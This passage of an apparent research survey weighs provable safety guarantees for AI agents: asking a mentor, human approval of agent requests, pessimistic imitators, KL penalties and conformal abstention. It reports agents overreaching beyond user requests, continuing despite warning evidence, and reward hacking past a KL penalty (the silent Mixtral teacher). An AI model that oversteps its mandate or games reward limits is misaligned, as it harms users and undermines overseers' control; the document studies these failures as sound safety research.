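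Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or blurred three to five facts in each of 300 database and software tasks and let agents ask a simulated colleague about them. With all the facts, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask, the best one solved fewer than 40% of the database tasks and about a tenth of the software tasks. No model asked about more than half of the missing facts in the software tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded targeted questions improved both the questions and the results of a smaller model, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other.

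The models in both benchmarks date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The results also count against the model's own judgement about when to ask, which the theorems don't rely on because they use a fixed rule. In 74% of the *AgentAbstain* failures where the problem surfaced only during the work, the agent had already received the evidence from a tool and continued. A rule in the software around the model could prevent some of these failures, for example by holding every bank transfer until a person decides. But the rule still has to recognize the cases it is for, so the detector is still needed.

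### The person who answers

In the theorems, the mentor sees the whole state and chooses an action before the next time step. People who supervise language-model agents usually have the easier task of reading a proposed action and approving or rejecting it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) tested how well people judge an agent's requests. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. For example, the user allows an auditor to see only summary totals, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send the file to the auditor. With a conventional prompt, which describes only the next action, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. With the best interface, which quotes the restriction and shows where the file came from, they still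 approved 24%. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

This study was small and exploratory, and harmful requests are presumably much rarer in real use, which may make people less watchful. Even so, it shows two ways in which approval differs from what the theorems assume. The conventional prompt hides part of the state from the mentor. People also answered the same kind of request differently depending on how the screen presented it, whereas Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action depends only on the state. Designers could come closer to these assumptions by asking the operator to name a dose without showing what the agent proposes.

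Giving users more control over when the agent asks doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, and this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". For 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, the agent asked, as the theorems require, and the person wrongly approved the action.

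Fatigue probably explains part of this pattern elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched to approving everything automatically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' design encourages this, because users must keep approving prompts to get work done. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. These findings support the case for agents that ask rarely. At 33 seconds each, the 51 questions a day from the one-thermometer plant would take an operator 28 minutes to answer.

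Supervisors can also intervene without being asked, whereas in the regret, catastrophe and precedent theorems the mentor acts only when the agent asks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. An operator who notices the gauges and steps in uninvited could make a real plant safer than its bound, but the theorems don't show by how much.

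### Whether the truth is on the list

The guarantees for the Bayesian agents require the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list. The list of all programs within generous computing limits very probably includes it, but no computer can work through such a list. Kosoy's list is finite, and a computer can work through it if it is short, but a short list may well leave out the real plant.

A practical compromise is to train several networks and treat them as the list. Cohen et al. consider this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Suppose five networks learn from the same plant records, none of which includes a temperature above 90 degrees. All five may extrapolate in the same way and rate a large dose at 95 degrees as normal. The imitator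 takes the lowest of the five probabilities, but in that case even the lowest would be too high.

Designers can find evidence that a list of candidate policies omits the operator's true policy, but they can't confirm that the list includes it. If the operator does something that had a very low probability under every candidate, the true policy was probably missing. If that never happens, it may still be missing, because the situation that would reveal this may not have come up yet. Plaut and colleagues face a similar problem, because their agent must know in advance a class of rules that contains the mentor's. They list this requirement and the assumption that the agent observes the whole state among the limits of their work.

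### When the agent is tied to an imitation

AI companies have a method that needs fewer resources to keep a trained agent close to human behaviour. They train a base model to predict what people write, then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent that earns more reward, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent always does something that the base model would do one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats (10 bits).

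*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., October 2024) stated that all leading language models used such a penalty. That is no longer quite true, because some recent training omits it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

The penalty only keeps the agent close to the imitator, which can differ from the operator. Suppose the operator would never give a fatal dose, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the agent always gives that dose, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinite from the operator.

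Cohen et al. prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator always leaves a gap of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take an event E that has never happened and that a short program can recognize, such as "the temperature reads exactly 90.00 degrees three times in a row".
2. Give every candidate policy on the imitator's list a twin. The twin behaves identically until E happens, and from then on it does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
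3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, mostly to describe E, the reward and the search for a high-reward policy. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. As in the proof of the precedent theorem, no amount of data changes this ratio until E happens.
5. Once E happens, an agent that pursues nearly maximal reward departs from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, for the rest of the run.

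Here, a reward-seeking agent can exploit a candidate that drops all restraint after E, whereas in the precedent theorem a similar twin keeps a pessimistic agent away from E.

The limit applies to the total over all actions, so a penalty that looks strict per action can be too loose. If Δ is 200 bits, an allowance of 0.01 bits per action reaches it after 20,000 actions, or two weeks at the plant. More demonstrations make simple unprecedented events rarer, but they help very little, because the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

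All of this matters only if the highest reward is not the best outcome. Cohen et al. assume that the reward is flawed and that outcomes with near-maximal reward are therefore probably bad. They concede that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. They also tested part of the argument on a real language model.

In the test, an agent built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

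With a 20-nat allowance, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher usually got an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. The first few silences used most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's teacher above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the agent was silent at least as often, although it had a smaller allowance per word.

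With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the imitator would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen et al. doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. The experiment shows that a fairly tight penalty can fail in the predicted way. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is always simple, which the theorem also requires, and silence is not a catastrophe.

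Cohen et al. propose measuring the divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. As long as the true candidate remains among those the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. This approach requires the agent to ask for help sometimes. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator on a real computer, which Cohen et al. call the biggest limitation of their work.

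Two related papers apply pessimism to the reward, but neither provides the missing imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training with a pessimistic reward model gave better results without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism when a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. It describes its theoretical setting as a simplified abstraction.

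### Counting every copy

A small added risk at each plant can add up to many accidents for a company that runs a thousand. In the simplest case from before, with one thermometer, L = 1 and an operator who follows one of two known rules, the added risk of an explosion is at most 3.2% over a million minutes. If a thousand plants each run their own agent, the company could expect up to 32 extra explosions in that time.

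If the plants share one memory, the same theorem gives a far better result. The theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the states, so the decisions of all the plants can be treated as a single sequence of a billion steps. With settings chosen for that many steps, the expected number of extra explosions across all the plants is at most 0.0056, and the number of random checks per plant falls from about 31,600 to about 5,600. (This calculation is not from Plaut and colleagues.) But every operator must follow the same rule, and every answer must reach all the other plants before their next decision.

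Sharing doesn't make the bound useful when it takes many numbers to describe a state. Suppose it takes 1,000 numbers to describe a language-model agent's state, and 10 million copies of the agent each take 100 actions a day. Together they make a trillion decisions in under three years. By then, even with every constant set to 1 and no logarithmic factor, the bound is still 98.6%. It falls to 1% only after 10^4004 decisions.

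The imitator's lifetime bound doesn't depend on the number of decisions, which is an advantage for large fleets. But if all the copies share a list of candidates and the true candidate is dropped from it, they all lose their protection at once. For a thousand plants, a 1% chance of that happening is harder to accept than ten separate failures.

### A limit on the error rate

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, give a guarantee that already works with current language models. The system scores its confidence in each answer and replies "I don't know" if the score is below a threshold. Users mark the answers as right or wrong, and the algorithm adjusts the threshold to keep the share of wrong answers among those given near a target α. Unless the system ends up abstaining almost always, the excess over α after T questions shrinks in proportion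 to 1/√T.

The theorem's assumptions are unusually weak. It holds for any language model and any confidence score, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's past behaviour. A poor confidence score makes the system abstain more. The theorem does not require a list of possibilities that includes the true one, or a measure of distance between states.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 and a smaller model answered streams of 60,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%. The actual rate ranged from 7.0% to 13.8% and mostly exceeded the target when most questions came from the harder of two sets. These rates are within the theorem's bound, which, with 1,000 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, is about 15% at that length even if the system answers every question. The guarantee covers only the stream as a whole, and 16–21% of the answers on the harder set were wrong, compared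 with 5–7% on the easier one.

For the plant, a target error rate of 10% would permit 100,000 wrong doses in a million. If each wrong dose had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an explosion, the plant would have less than a 0.005% chance of surviving. The threshold also improves only through feedback on answers already given, so the system has to survive its errors to learn from them. A target error rate suits a question-answering service, where wrong answers can usually be corrected, but it doesn't limit the total chance of a catastrophe.

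### Doing without the mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut try to limit how bad each error can be, without relying on a mentor. They point out that having a human supervise every system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. In each round, their agent sees an input and either commits to an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work at one central input, and its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

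Caution is provably both necessary and limited. If the average distance of the inputs from the centre is infinite, then for some reward function an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

The other impossibility result applies the two-world argument to inputs that all lie at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. Committing always earns 1 in one world and always loses LT − 1 in the other. With L = 1 and a million rounds, committing once in the bad world loses 999,999, while never committing in the good world forgoes 1,000,000. Any agent therefore has an expected regret of about half a million in at least one of the two worlds. An agent can rule out the loss only by always abstaining, in which case it learns nothing.

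For less extreme inputs, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that commits only within a distance of ln T from the centre. It divides this region into small cells and stops committing in a cell once the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. But with one-dimensional inputs and constants of 1, the regret bound for a million rounds is 1.9 million, even if no input falls outside the region. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million. The algorithm's bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 25 million rounds.

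Compared with conformal abstention, this agent limits the size of its errors but needs much stronger assumptions. L and the amount of noise in the rewards must be known. Abstaining must also always be safe, which may be true for a reactor that can sit idle but not for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss.

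### A guide to design or a claim of safety

One view is that these theorems are idealizations that identify the right design and the assumptions it needs. Plaut and colleagues hope that acting cautiously when uncertain may be more powerful than people have suspected. Cohen et al. want their result to motivate "a major industry effort" to build a pessimistic imitator of human behaviour. On this view, vacuous bounds are a reason to improve the proofs, and an agent can behave far better than its bound guarantees.

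The opposing view is that the theorems are too far from practice to support any claim of safety. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage", partly because of the computation it requires. A slight violation of an assumption can also void a guarantee completely, as in the example of the detector that misses one state in a hundred. Calling a system provably safe because of these theorems would mislead the people who live near the plant.

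The sceptics are right that the guarantees do not support safety claims about language-model agents. These agents do not reliably ask for help, people approve many harmful requests, nobody can confirm that the agent's candidate models include the true one, and the catastrophe bound is vacuous in high dimensions. The guarantees are more applicable to a narrow controller with one or two sensors, because engineers could check most of the conditions.

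The idealization objection is much weaker against the negative results. Every agent that lacks help or prior knowledge fails in the example of the two worlds with a trap, and a more complicated world doesn't make that problem easier. The KL result exposed a weakness in a method that companies were already using. Designers can use such results to reject a design even when no theorem is strong enough to show that a design is safe.

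The positive guarantees differ widely in how much they can tell someone who has to decide whether to deploy a system. From most to least useful, they are:

1. **The catastrophe bound.** It limits the total added chance of disaster over a stated run, and designers can calculate it in advance. With one or two sensors, a consistent operator and shared answers, it can be low enough to use.
2. **Conformal abstention.** It works with existing language models and needs few assumptions. It ranks below the catastrophe bound because it limits only an error rate, so it suits errors that are small and that users report.
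3. **The imitation bound on actions the mentor never takes.** It covers any number of decisions, but nobody can yet run the algorithm at scale, and few real mentors have a probability of exactly zero for every fatal action.
4. **The precedent bound.** It faces the same computing problem, also requires an estimate of how complicated the harm is, and lapses once the mentor has caused the event.
5. **Regret bounds, with or without a mentor.** They permit late disasters and any harm that the reward omits, and most of them are vacuous at realistic horizons.
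6. **Query bounds.** They help an owner decide how many operators to employ, and the evidence on fatigue makes that more than a question of cost. They don't limit harm.
7. **Guarantees in the limit.** They permit any disaster during the time in which anyone will actually use the system.
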